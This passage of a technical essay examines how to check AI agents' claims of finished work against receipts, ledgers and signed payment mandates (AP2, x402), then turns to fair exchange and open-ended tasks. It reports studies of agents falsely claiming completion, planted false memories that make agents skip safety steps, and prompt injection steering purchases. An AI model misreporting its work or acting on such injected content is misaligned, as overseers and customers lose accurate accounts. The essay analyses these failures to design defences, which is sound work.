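Only the third step is a simple lookup. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) divides the work similarly. A program checks whether the agent called a named tool, what arguments it supplied, and whether a tool is absent from the recorded calls. A separate checker that uses a language model handles claims that need interpretation.

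The program needs a shared vocabulary to compare prose with tool calls. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of 5,450 final reports, sorts both into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. These types are enough for statistics, but they don't distinguish a refund on the wrong order from one on the right order, so the shop's program would also have to compare order numbers and amounts.

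A real receipt can also fail to support the claim it seems to match. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both test cases. The final file differed from every version it had run, so any successful run in the log used an earlier version. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes similar cases of false claims alongside real edits and passing tests. For a refund, the program should require a final status from the payment service.

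The *AgentSWE* results suggest checking claims of success first. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records.

### NabaOS

NabaOS, which Abhinaba Basu described in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* in March 2026, has the model help with the first two steps. The harness gives the model each tool's output with the identifier of its receipt, and the model tags every factual claim in its answer with a source type and a receipt. The source types come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy and include direct tool output, inference, external source and absence.

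A program then checks each claim according to its type. "Alice sent you three emails" must match a receipt with a count of three, and "no emails found" must match one with a count of zero. "Alice seems worried" is an inference, so the program checks only that the emails exist and tells the user that the rest is the agent's interpretation.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 simulated responses in four languages. Of these responses, 1,200 contained planted errors and 600 were sound. NabaOS caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. It also flagged 4% of the sound responses.

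Oddly, the first figure isn't 100%. Basu calls this lookup deterministic, and each planted reference used an identifier that matched no tool call, so every lookup should fail. Basu doesn't explain the other 5.8%. Most likely, the program didn't recognize those references in the response and so never looked them up.

The figures have other problems. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error were equally common, so the overall rate should equal the average of their rates, which is 87%. With 200 cases of each type, each rate from a single pass should also be a multiple of 0.5%, but none is. The rates may be averages over several passes, but I would treat them as rough until someone repeats the test.

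NabaOS also depends on the model to tag its own claims. Models did so as instructed in about 85% to 92% of responses, and the program treats the rest as having no evidence. A model that tags a guess as direct tool output may get it past the check, although the program can detect invented calls and wrong counts without tags. Basu acknowledges this limitation and also that real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

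### Epistemic Guard

Maxwell's Epistemic Guard, published in November 2026, checks an agent's claims without needing the model to tag anything. It first masks negations, conditionals, quotations and code. A small neural network then scores the remaining clauses for whether they claim a completed action. Ordinary code compares those claims with the receipts of successful calls, checking the number of actions and any file, web address or email address the agent names. If a claim has no match, the software marks the clause and supplies a prompt for the model to correct it.

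On a fixed set of 250 cases, Epistemic Guard was right 93.2% of the time. It caught 118 of 122 false claims and wrongly flagged 13 of 128 sound reports. When Maxwell withheld the receipts, false alarms rose from 13 to 35, so comparing reports with receipts does help. But 100 of the 250 cases came from agents that had no tools. The program could judge those cases without receipts, and its accuracy on them was 91% with or without them.

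Maxwell also tested the software on 60 live runs in which agents called tools through the signing proxy and some calls were deliberately made to fail. It caught 25 of 26 false claims but also flagged 13 of 34 sound reports. Six of the false alarms involved tool names that the software didn't recognize, such as "git_commit". The other seven were honest statements of the form "attempted X, but failed", which the software split at the comma, treating the first half as a claim of success. This mistake is serious because an agent that has to rewrite an honest admission may leave out the failure.

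Maxwell ran two language models as judges on the same cases and gave them the list of executed calls. Epistemic Guard beat both on the fixed set. On the live runs, one of them, Mistral-NeMo, was right 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for Epistemic Guard. The difference is two reports, which could easily be chance. Mistral-NeMo is a 2024 model, and Maxwell didn't test current commercial ones. The main advantage of Epistemic Guard here is that it was about eight times faster and didn't need a graphics processor.

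The two papers also disagree about NabaOS. In Basu's paper, its main function is to check prose against tool receipts. Maxwell describes it as a system that enforces signed policies and doesn't do this check. Maxwell cites the software's code repository and not Basu's paper, so the released software may lack the feature, or Maxwell may have overlooked it. Anyone who wants to use NabaOS for this check should test it first.

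### How many flags would be right

False claims made up 43% of Maxwell's live test, far more than a shop would normally see. Let $b$ be the share of reports that are false, $s$ the share of false reports that the program flags, and $f$ the share of sound reports that it flags. The chance that a flagged report is really false is

$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

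Suppose 5% of reports are false, which is close to the 6% of all runs that Advani found in simulated customer service. With $s = 25/26$ and $f = 13/34$ from the live test, 1,000 reports would divide like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Sound reports | 363 | 587 | 950 |
| All reports | 411 | 589 | 1,000 |

Only 48 of the 411 flags, about 12%, would be right. Staff who investigated every flag would soon come to expect false alarms, and might start to dismiss the flags. The program is more useful for clearing reports, because only 2 of the 589 it passed would be false.

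The 12% is uncertain because the test had only 34 sound reports. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24%, which would make 17% of flags right, to 55%, which would make 8% right. At the 10% rate from the fixed cases, about a third would be right. For half to be right, the rate would have to fall to about 5%.

Maxwell defends the trade-off by arguing that a false alarm leads to one rewrite, while a missed false claim can corrupt later work. This argument is reasonable if rewriting is automatic and harmless. But the model would have to rewrite 363 sound reports out of every 1,000, and each rewrite could introduce a new error.

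### Notices written from the ledger

In a stricter design, the harness writes the completion notice itself from the ledger of receipts, and nothing the model writes can change the status. This avoids most of these problems because the harness doesn't interpret the model's prose.

In *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), a program checks the log of attempts when an agent stops, and ignores the agent's own account. It marks the task on its list as completed if the log contains a successful attempt, and as failed otherwise. The program may store the agent's explanation of a failure, but only for reporting.

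The ledger must contain the right kind of evidence for each line of the notice. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) generates its list of effects from recorded tool calls instead of the agent's summary. For each condition, it specifies whether the record of calls is enough or a program must inspect the delivered result. The record of calls isn't enough to verify the shop's refund.

The notice may also have to change later. The design in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) accepts a completion report only after it has observed the required state. If it doesn't observe that state within the time limit, it ends the task as unverified. If later observations contradict an accepted report, it reclassifies the report as a false completion. In one set of runs on a healthy system without this check, agents made 21 false completion reports.

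Requiring the model to write status markers in a fixed format is a poor substitute for checking receipts. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a harness that required such markers ended 22.7% of runs because one was missing, and only 1.6% because the model claimed completion too early. The paper concludes that a model's progress reports are useful for diagnosis, but unsafe to rely on alone when harness events can show the same thing.

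The main drawback of the stricter design is that a ledger doesn't record most of what makes a report useful, such as why the agent chose a refund over a replacement, or that the customer complained about a second product. Developers also have to write a template for every kind of action. A long task may produce hundreds of entries, and if the model chooses which ones to show, it can leave out the failures. The harness should therefore list every side effect, even if this makes the notice tedious to read.

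In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) keep more of the model's prose. Their harness decides which of the user's requests count as complete, and the model then writes its reply from the records of those requests and a list of unfinished work. If the reply is invalid, a summary generated by ordinary code replaces it. But Shrestha and colleagues don't guarantee that the model's reply is faithful to the records.

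The shop should probably show the notice first and the model's comments below it, labelled as unchecked. The staff might still read only the comments, so the harness should also remove any claims of completed actions from the comments. Maxwell's detector would do much less harm in this role, because if it removed a true sentence about the refund, the notice would still contain the fact.

### Checking an explanation before the action

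Checking a report afterwards can't stop a mistaken refund. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, propose checking the agent's explanation before the tool runs. In their July 2026 design, the model attaches a form to each tool call that states the purpose, the tool, the expected effect, the risk and any untrusted content that the agent has read. A server compares the form with facts it holds independently, such as a record of what the user asked for. An amount, for instance, must satisfy

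$$\text{amount in the call} \leq \text{amount in the explanation} \leq \text{amount the user allowed}.$$

Suppose the staff member approved 40 dollars. If the call is for 400 dollars and the explanation gives 40, the first inequality fails. If both amounts are 400, the second fails. The server denies the call in either case. If information is missing or uncertain, the server sends the call to a person for review.

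The explanation can never authorize anything. The system orders the possible decisions as allow, review and deny, and takes the strictest one from the ordinary permission check $d_0$, the explanation check $d_E$ and the other controls on effects $d_X$:

$$d^* = \max\{d_0, d_E, d_X\}.$$

A persuasive explanation therefore can't get a forbidden refund approved, but an explanation that contradicts the facts can stop a permitted one.

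Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, including 96 in which the explanation or the call clearly contradicted the server's facts. The full check denied all 96, while a system that accepted any written justification allowed 60 of them. The expected answers came from the same rules as the software, so the perfect score shows only that the software follows its rules. In a second test, with a working server, the check blocked all 48 contradictory requests. Every request that passed ended as a draft, so no actions were carried out.

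Real models had trouble with the forms. With four hosted models, the decision matched the expected one in 71 of 96 first attempts. Zhu and Wang then gave the models feedback and one chance to repair each form, including those that were already correct, and the number of matches fell to 66. This small drop may be due to chance, but the result gives little support to the idea that rewriting is harmless.

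The method could catch a refund on the wrong order, but only if the record of the request names the right one.

### Memories of finished work

A false report can outlast the conversation if the agent saves it. A week later, the agent might read "refund already paid" in its notes and repeat this to the customer. Epistemic Guard tries to keep such notes out of memory by accepting only entries signed by approved sources, which don't include the model's own narration. In Maxwell's tests, it accepted all 200 authorized entries and blocked all 100 unauthorized ones.

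*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, August 2026) describes a defense against attackers who plant false memories that a required safety step, such as validating a source, has already been done. The design leaves the memory unchanged and checks a claim when the agent is about to act on it. The harness keeps a separate ledger that only the code carrying out the actions can write to. If the agent tries to skip the step, the harness looks for a ledger entry for the same step and subject. If there is none, the harness carries out the step regardless of what the memory contains.

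In tests with reworded false memories, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 295 of 300 trials without a defence and in none with the ledger. With the ledger, agents could still skip steps that had really been done already. Signing the memories didn't help, because the attacker controlled a component with permission to write them. GPT-4o is an old model, but the ledger check doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

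Rahman and Kim note that the harness protects only the decisions it checks, and that an old entry remains valid indefinitely. If the agent checked an order for earlier refunds on Monday, a colleague could have paid one by Tuesday, yet Monday's entry would still be valid. The same rule would also be risky for the refund itself. Repeating a validation is harmless, but if a crash kept a refund out of the ledger, repeating that step would pay the customer twice unless the request reused the original idempotency key.

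A false claim can also produce genuine records. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that said it could see a page of reservation details, although it hadn't taken the snapshot it needed. It then created two real calendar events with the reservation number, flight times and the status "confirmed". Receipts for those events would be valid, and another agent might later take the events as proof of the booking. A checking program therefore needs to check each claim against the system that is the authority for it, which for a flight is the airline's system rather than the calendar.

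### Claims passed between agents

When one agent hands work to another, as when the shop's refund agent reports to a bookkeeping agent, its report may be the only account the second agent gets. The receiving software may accept that report on weak evidence. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) illustrates this with a function that accepts a coding agent's work if its message contains the text "tests: pass", which any agent can write without running a test.

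Warnings written in prose often get lost when models pass information along. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) had language models summarize claims marked "UNVERIFIED" or compress them for storage. The summarizers lost the warning in 10% to 13% of outputs, and the compressors in 36% to 90%, depending on the model. Models that had to approve actions were often more willing to do so when the warning was missing. If each handoff had an independent 12% chance of losing the warning, it would survive five handoffs only about half the time. Hu mostly tested small models, so current ones may do better. But the recommended fix, storing the status in a separate field attached to the claim, is simple enough to use anyway.

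Passing on the evidence is safer still. In *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026), agents hand over references to registered facts, which their messages can't alter, and the recipient must recheck the evidence before acting. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) extends this to chains of delegation. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B must get proof from C and remains accountable to A for the whole task.

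*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) works out a full protocol for such messages. An agent that asks another to refund 120 dollars might add that Alice approved refunds of up to 200 dollars on this order. Its message includes the relevant log records, proof that they are in the log, and a signature from a service that the agent doesn't control. The receiver checks this evidence and marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the agent's own report can never be marked as proven.

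Agents choose the names of their own calls, so the check has to establish what Alice approved. An agent could ask her to approve reading a file and name the call "refund-81-approved". To prevent this, the protocol links the approval to the recorded request. In an earlier version, a receiver that relied on the overall verdict would have accepted approval of a 5-dollar refund as support for a 50-dollar one. Ghosh fixed this by also checking that the approval covers the current request.

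Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of them false. The receiver fully accepted 10 of the false messages, marked 76 as unproven and rejected the rest. Those 10 all relied on genuine but outdated evidence, such as a record of tests that passed before someone changed the code. Ghosh suggests that receivers set a maximum age for evidence. Plain A2A, the protocol for delegating work between agents, accepted all 712 false messages because it has no way to check such claims.

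These results come from Ghosh's own list of possible lies. The protocol depends on an honest signing service and supports only four types of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a website, and that it wrote a file. The shop's agent could prove that it had approval for the refund but not that the payment service paid it. It also couldn't prove that it made no other refunds, because the sender chooses which records to include.

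*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) notes that even when a handoff correctly marks an operation as complete, the receiving model may perform it again. The shop's harness should therefore pass on the refund's idempotency key with the receipt, and attach that key to any repeat of the request.

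## Payments: mandates, receipts and disputes

Payment companies already keep ledgers, reserve money before they move it, and reverse payments that go wrong. Newer protocols add signed proof of what a person allowed an agent to buy. Payments are therefore probably the best setting for checking an agent's report against outside evidence. But some ordinary complaints, such as a parcel containing the wrong product, depend on evidence that no payment system holds.

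### From authorization to chargeback

Before the shop could refund the faulty product, it had to charge the customer's card. A card payment can involve five steps:

| Step | What happens | Closest mechanism | What an agent can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | The customer's bank approves 40 dollars and holds it | Prepare | "The bank has approved the payment" |
| Capture | The shop claims the money | Commit | "The shop has charged the card" |
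| Void | The shop cancels before capture | Abort | "The shop cancelled the payment before charging the card" |
| Refund | The shop sends money back after capture | Compensation | "The shop has issued a refund" |
| Chargeback | The bank takes the money back after a complaint | Compensation that the other side starts | "The bank has reversed the payment" |

At authorization, the customer's bank, called the *issuer*, sets the amount aside but doesn't transfer it. Shops that sell physical goods usually capture the payment when they ship. Until then, they can void the authorization, which releases the money. After capture, they can only send a refund, which is a separate transaction.

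The likeness to two-phase commit is limited. The issuer's hold expires, often after about a week, so it has the same weakness as a hotel hold. The issuer is also the only party that votes. Nothing in the protocol represents the parcel, so a shop can capture the money and ship nothing.

Even after capture, customers can often dispute a charge for several months, and the issuer can then take the money back from the shop. In two-phase commit, by contrast, no participant can reverse a committed transaction on its own.

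Chargebacks can also cause a duplicate that idempotency keys don't prevent. Suppose the customer tires of waiting for the 40-dollar refund and disputes the charge with the card issuer, and the shop's agent sends the refund the same day. The customer may get 80 dollars. The refund's key can't identify the chargeback as a repeat, because a different company started the chargeback in a different system. Some payment services block refunds on disputed charges, but both can still go through, so the agent should check for an open dispute before sending a refund.

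### One purchase through AP2

An authorization shows that the issuer approved a payment, but not that the customer asked an agent to make it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, addresses this with *mandates*, signed statements of what the user allows. A *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy, and a *payment mandate* covers how much it may pay and to whom.

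The sample data in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describe an agent that buys a pair of limited-edition sneakers while the user is away:

1. The agent drafts two *open mandates*, which set limits before there is a final order. One allows a single pair of the sneakers from one merchant. The other allows a payment of up to 200 dollars to that merchant. Both expire after an hour and contain the agent's public key, so nobody without the matching private key can use them.
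2. A *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary code with no language model in it, shows the limits to the user. Once the user approves, it signs both mandates.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a *checkout* that lists one pair at 199 dollars.
4. The agent's software signs two *closed mandates* for this purchase only. Both contain a hash of the merchant's checkout, so neither is valid for a different cart.
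5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandates against the limits and issues a payment token.
6. The merchant checks the checkout mandates and sends the token to its payment processor, which confirms that the token belongs to this checkout.
7. The processor signs a *payment receipt*, and the merchant signs a *checkout receipt*.

If the user is present, the open mandates are unnecessary. The user approves the final order, and the trusted surface signs the closed mandates directly.

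| Item | Signer in this example | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | The trusted surface, for the user | Merchant |
| Open payment mandate | The trusted surface, for the user | Credential provider, processor and sometimes the card network |
| Checkout | Merchant | Merchant, when the mandate comes back |
| Closed checkout mandate | The agent's software | Merchant |
| Closed payment mandate | The agent's software | Credential provider, processor and sometimes the card network |
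| Checkout receipt | Merchant | Anyone reviewing a dispute |
| Payment receipt | Payment processor | Anyone reviewing a dispute |

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all of this checking to be done in ordinary code, even if a company uses a language model for its other communication.

However, AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign on the user's behalf, and the sample mandates use a provider's key. The merchant then has to trust the company's statement that the user agreed.

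### What the two receipts cover

Each receipt contains a status, its issuer, the time and a hash of the corresponding closed mandate. A successful checkout receipt adds an order number. A payment receipt has a payment number and can include confirmation numbers from the payment service and the card network.

The only statuses are "Success" and "Error", so a payment receipt has no separate status for a payment that the issuer has authorized but the merchant hasn't captured. Neither receipt has a field for shipment, delivery or a later refund. With both receipts, the agent can report that the merchant accepted the order and that the processor reported a successful payment, but not that the sneakers have shipped.

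Receipts also help prevent double purchases. The agent's software must not sign a second, overlapping closed mandate under the same open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first. AP2 also requires that the agent's language model be unable to alter these receipts. But preventing double purchases depends mainly on the agent's side, because the credential provider, network and processor are allowed, but not required, to reject overlapping mandates.

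The rule has the same drawback as a prepared transaction with a missing coordinator. If the first receipt is lost, the agent can't safely try another merchant. It has to find out what happened to the first order or ask the user, and the open mandates may expire in the meantime.

### Valid signatures on a bad purchase

AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or message take control of an agent. Its mandates are meant to limit the damage. If a malicious page steers the agent to a worse merchant, the purchase should fail unless the user allowed that merchant and that price.

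This works only if someone sets the limits. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes containment as something that depends on each deployment and that the protocol doesn't guarantee. AP2's sample agent for absent users fills in a list of allowed payees and a price range, but the sample for users who are present leaves the limits empty. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv (2026) argues that signatures in version 0.2 of the protocol protect a transaction after signing, so they can't show that it reflects the user's intent if someone manipulated the information that led to it. For example, an agent might show the user a fake bargain, and the user might sign a valid mandate for it.

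The checking software can have gaps too. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) modelled AP2 and three other protocols in Tamarin, a program that searches for sequences of events that break a stated rule. They found 40 previously undocumented problems, ten of them in AP2. In one, AP2's Python software accepted the wrong merchant because the approved entry had no identifier and the two merchants' names and websites matched. In another, the software could skip checking the link between a payment and the final checkout if the calling program didn't supply the expected value. The faults are in the rules or the sample software, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that every live service has them.

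### Who runs AP2 and who uses it

Google has donated AP2, now at version 0.2, to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in without passwords. FIDO working groups are continuing to develop the specification. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a separate standard for carts and checkouts, supports AP2 as an extension. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* requires the signature on the checkout mandate to cover the merchant's signature, which binds both sides to the same terms. The August 2026 version of UCP activates the extension only when both the merchant and the shopping platform support it.

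There is little evidence of how many people pay this way. AP2's documentation gives no transaction figures and describes purchases that users fully delegate to agents as a near-future development. AP2's sample agents use mock payment services.

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, issuers and card networks don't routinely exchange details of what a consumer authorized an agent to do. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for feedback.

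### Signed offers and receipts in x402

A shopping agent may also need to buy data or a computation from another program, often for less than a cent. The x402 protocol builds payment into an ordinary web request. It takes its name from HTTP status 402, "Payment Required", which went largely unused for decades. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, describe the usual exchange:

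1. The agent requests a resource, such as a weather forecast.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its payment terms.
3. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request with the payment attached.
4. The server asks a *facilitator*, a service that handles the payment, to check it and settle it on a blockchain.
5. The server returns the forecast with code 200.

Under x402's optional *Signed Offers & Receipts* extension, the server sends a signed *offer* with each set of terms in step 2 and a signed *receipt* with the successful response in step 5. The offer contains the resource's address, the type of payment, the blockchain network, the price, the server's payment address and an expiry time, by default five minutes later. The receipt contains the resource's address, the payer, the network and the time. It can also include the blockchain transaction's identifier, but this is off by default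 for privacy.

The offer is useful because it commits the server to a price. Jiang and colleagues found that an x402 client could pay without first checking that the payment terms came from the right server. Requiring a signed offer and checking that the signing key belongs to the server's domain should prevent this.

An x402 receipt doesn't describe what the server delivered, although according to x402's documentation receipts "prove delivery". If an agent pays a tenth of a cent for today's weather forecast, it gets the same receipt, apart from the time, whether the server sends that forecast, last week's or an empty page. The receipts therefore fail Zhu and Chang's test for evidence of the service. They show only that the holder of the key stated that it had served this address to this payer.

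The receipt doesn't state the price, either. The software that matches a receipt to an offer compares the address, the network and the payer, and checks that the receipt is less than an hour old. If the agent buys the same forecast twice in an hour at different prices, each receipt matches both offers. Including the transaction identifier in the receipt would help, because the blockchain records the amount paid.

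A hash of the response would be a more useful addition, because the buyer could then prove which forecast the server had sent, though not that the forecast was good. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) identifies a limit that applies to any pay-per-use protocol when the service's computation is hidden. If a language-model service bills for reasoning that the buyer can't see, a hash of the final answer doesn't show whether the bill was right.

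The server sends the receipt with its response, so a buyer who pays and gets nothing has no receipt. The buyer can still use the signed offer and the blockchain record to show that the server quoted a price and received the money, but these can't show that the server failed to deliver.

Buyers should also save a copy of the server's public key, because the server may later remove the key from its website, and someone checking an old receipt won't find it there. Without the extension, the buyer has less to save. According to an individual draft submitted to the IETF, x402's basic payment response contains only a reference from the facilitator, so an auditor must contact the facilitator to validate it.

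The x402 protocol is currently at version 2. Coinbase created it and has handed it over to the x402 Foundation. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that the x402 Foundation had begun operating in July, with 40 members including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

Figures on x402's use differ. HODL FM's *Big Tech Backs x402 Open Payment Protocol* cites Dune Analytics data showing a peak of 13.7 million transactions in one week of November 2025, then between 29,000 and 1.1 million a week in early 2026. Jiang and colleagues cite the project's own figure of more than 75 million in a recent 30-day period, or about 17.5 million a week. Use may have recovered, or the two sources may count transactions differently. Neither figure shows how many payments came from agents buying something they needed.

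### Why someone has to go first

The case of the buyer without a receipt is an example of the *fair exchange* problem. Two parties who distrust each other want to swap a payment for a receipt so that either both get what they want or neither does. Even and Yacobi showed in 1980 that no fixed procedure can guarantee this for signed contracts without a third party.

Suppose the buyer and the seller exchange $n$ messages, one at a time. Let $B_k = 1$ if the buyer has enough information to produce a valid receipt after message $k$, and $0$ otherwise. Let $S_k = 1$ if the seller has enough information to collect the payment after message $k$, and $0$ otherwise. Both start at 0 and must end at 1.

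A message adds only to what its recipient has, so $B$ and $S$ can't change at the same message. Let message $k$ be the first at which either changes. Then

$$B_k + S_k = 1.$$

At that moment, one party has what it wanted and the other doesn't. The first can simply stop replying, so the exchange isn't fair.

Unlike the Two Generals problem, the fair exchange problem remains even if the network is perfect, because one party may cheat. Pagnia and Gärtner gave a more general proof in 1999, showing that a solution to fair exchange would also solve the agreement problem that Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had proved impossible.

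Designers of real protocols have to choose whether the buyer or the seller takes the risk. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated a failure in each case. In one x402 payment scheme, the server accepted a signed voucher and delivered the service, but couldn't collect because the buyer's balance had since fallen. In the Machine Payments Protocol, a similar system from Stripe and Tempo Labs, the buyer's payment became final but the delivery failed with a server error. With a simple retry, the buyer paid again, but not when the retry used the original payment credential. Li, Wang and Wang also found unpaid services in x402, as well as buyers who paid but got nothing.

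One way to limit losses is to keep each exchange small. A buyer who pays a tenth of a cent per forecast loses very little if one doesn't arrive, and can stop using that server. This doesn't help with a larger single purchase, such as a 199-dollar pair of sneakers.

### Calling on a third party only when needed

A third party could handle every exchange by collecting both items and then passing them on, but it would be slow and expensive. In the *optimistic* protocols that Asokan and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, it does nothing unless something goes wrong. A version for payments and receipts could work like this:

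1. The buyer sends the seller an encrypted payment order that only the third party can unlock, with proof that it contains the right payment.
2. The seller checks the proof and sends a signed receipt.
3. The buyer sends the payment order in a form that the seller can use.

If the buyer stops after step 2, the seller sends the encrypted order and the receipt to the third party. The third party decrypts the order for the seller and forwards the receipt to the buyer. If the seller never sends a receipt, the buyer can ask the third party to cancel. The third party records its first decision, so it can't both cancel and complete the same exchange.

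This requires a third party that both sides trust and can eventually reach. It also works only for items where the third party can undo one side of the exchange or replace the other. The third party can do this for a payment or a digital signature, but it can't produce another pair of limited-edition sneakers.

Chargebacks resemble an optimistic protocol because the issuer and the card network step in only if someone complains. The issuer can undo the payment, which gives the buyer some protection against a dishonest shop. The third party in Asokan and colleagues' design can settle a dispute by checking signatures, but a card network may have to judge whether a shoe is defective.

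Payments that settle in cryptocurrency usually have no equivalent dispute process. Once a transfer is final, the buyer normally needs the seller's cooperation to get the money back. x402's signed receipts may be useful evidence in a dispute, but they don't establish who would decide it.

### What the evidence settles in a dispute

In an AP2 dispute, someone must first gather the evidence. The reviewer then checks both mandates under the usual rules, recomputes the hash of the merchant's checkout, and confirms that each receipt refers to the right closed mandate. If everything matches, the records count as evidence under AP2 of what the user and each company saw.

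The records may be hard to collect. The credential provider, the network and the processor can supply the payment mandate and its receipt, but the merchant and the shopping agent hold the record of what the agent bought, so a card network would have to get it from a party to the dispute. AP2 doesn't yet define an automatic way to request this record, how long anyone must keep it, or how to decide the dispute.

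The value of the evidence depends on the complaint:

| Complaint | What AP2's records can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "I never approved this" | The signed limits and the agent's purchase within them | Whether the user understood the limits, or someone manipulated the agent |
| "The price was wrong" | The price in the checkout and the payment mandate | Whether the merchant later captured a different amount |
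| "The sneakers never arrived" | The merchant accepted the order | Whether the merchant shipped them and where the parcel went |
| "They are the wrong sneakers" | The product and price that the merchant promised | What was in the parcel |
| "I never got my refund" | The original payment | Whether the merchant sent a refund and the issuer credited it |

A courier's record could fill part of the gap in the third row, but even a signature at the door shows only that a parcel arrived. Someone has to open it to check that it contains the right sneakers. An agent that reports "your sneakers have been delivered" based on the courier's record is therefore claiming slightly more than its evidence supports, and the gap is much larger if it relies on the payment receipt.

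The first row raises a harder question of liability. If a malicious web page leads an agent to buy something useless within the user's limits, the mandates make the purchase look authorized, but the user would call it a mistake or a fraud. The distinction matters because in the United States, for example, federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to 50 dollars. AP2 provides evidence that card networks can use to develop rules for such cases, but it doesn't decide whether the user, the merchant or the agent's provider should pay.

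### What payments have that an email lacks

Payments are easier to check than most things agents do for four reasons:

- **An agreed unit.** A program can compare the 40 dollars the staff approved with the 40 dollars in the ledger.
- **A counterparty with a ledger.** The issuer and the payment service keep records that the agent can't edit.
- **A reversal procedure.** Voids, refunds and chargebacks have defined steps, and each leaves its own record.
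- **Rules on losses.** Contracts, network rules and consumer law help to decide who pays when the evidence is incomplete.

AP2's price-range rule defines its limits as whole numbers of cents, but the short example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50. A program that read that figure as cents would reject any purchase above about one dollar.

The shop's confirmation email has almost none of these advantages. A program can't compare any part of its text with what the staff meant. The customer's mail server may keep a log, but the shop can't normally inspect it, and nobody can recall the message after delivery. If the email leads the customer to believe wrongly that the refund has arrived, the card network has no procedure for correcting that belief, and its rules don't specify who should pay for the trouble it causes.

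## Where the mechanisms fail: open-ended and real-world actions

Suppose the faulty product was a 40-dollar water filter that leaked under the customer's kitchen sink, and the staff member asks the agent to "resolve the customer's complaint" rather than to refund 40 dollars. The agent may still pay a refund, but it may also send a plumber, phone the customer to apologize, and offer a discount. Each action can leave a receipt, but even all the receipts together don't show that the agent has resolved the complaint.

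| | "Refund the customer 40 dollars" | "Resolve the customer's complaint" |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | A final 40-dollar refund on this order | Nobody has said |
| Who can confirm it | The payment service | The customer and the plumber, each in part |
| When the result is known | Within days | Perhaps a year later |
| Whether the harness can hold it back | Yes, until someone approves it | Not the words of a phone call |
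| How much of the job a receipt covers | Nearly all | Only the parts that leave receipts |

Companies that sell customer service agents already have to define success for such tasks. Intercom counts a conversation with its agent, Fin, as a "resolution" if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory (a reply such as "Ok thanks" is enough) or leaves without asking for more help. The second case is an "assumed resolution". A program can easily apply this definition, but it can't distinguish a customer who leaves satisfied from one who gives up, so an assumed resolution fails Zhu and Chang's test.

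In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest, an Intercom customer, objected that a human colleague would write to someone in the same chat only if the issue still needed solving. Intercom replied that it had been wrong to say a colleague's reply stops a conversation from counting as a resolution.

### No agreed condition for success

The shop could list what it expects: a refund, a dry cupboard and an apology. But the customer may care most about a box of photographs that the leak ruined. Economists call an agreement *incomplete* if it leaves out something that later matters. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and needs pure coal. Coal has many possible impurities, and the two companies can't easily specify in advance which ones matter. If ash turns out to be the problem ten years later, the contract may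 allow the mine to supply high-ash coal.

For some tasks, nobody can state a usable condition for checking the work, even after it is done. A program can confirm that an agent opened every file in a review, but the agent may not have read them through, as in OverclaimBench. An agent can also read a line without working out what it implies, so a record that it read every line wouldn't prove that the review was thorough.

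Negotiation poses a different problem because the other party has good reason to hide how much it would concede. Suppose the agent persuades the filter's manufacturer to cover 60% of the damage and reports that this was the best deal available. A signed agreement proves that the manufacturer agreed to 60%, but not that it would have refused to pay 80%.

### No one who can vouch for the repair

After the plumber's visit, the agent reports that the leak has stopped. In end-to-end terms, the endpoint is a pipe, which can't send an acknowledgment. The agent has to rely on a report from the plumber, who wants to be paid, or from the customer, who may not know what to look for.

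In the theory of incomplete contracts, which Hart developed with Sanford Grossman and John Moore, a fact is *observable* if both parties to an agreement can see it, and *verifiable* if they can also prove it to an outsider, such as a court. If the new joint drips, the plumber and the customer can both see it, but the shop may receive two opposing statements and have no way to tell which is true. A badly fitted joint behind a wall isn't even observable, because only the plumber has seen it.

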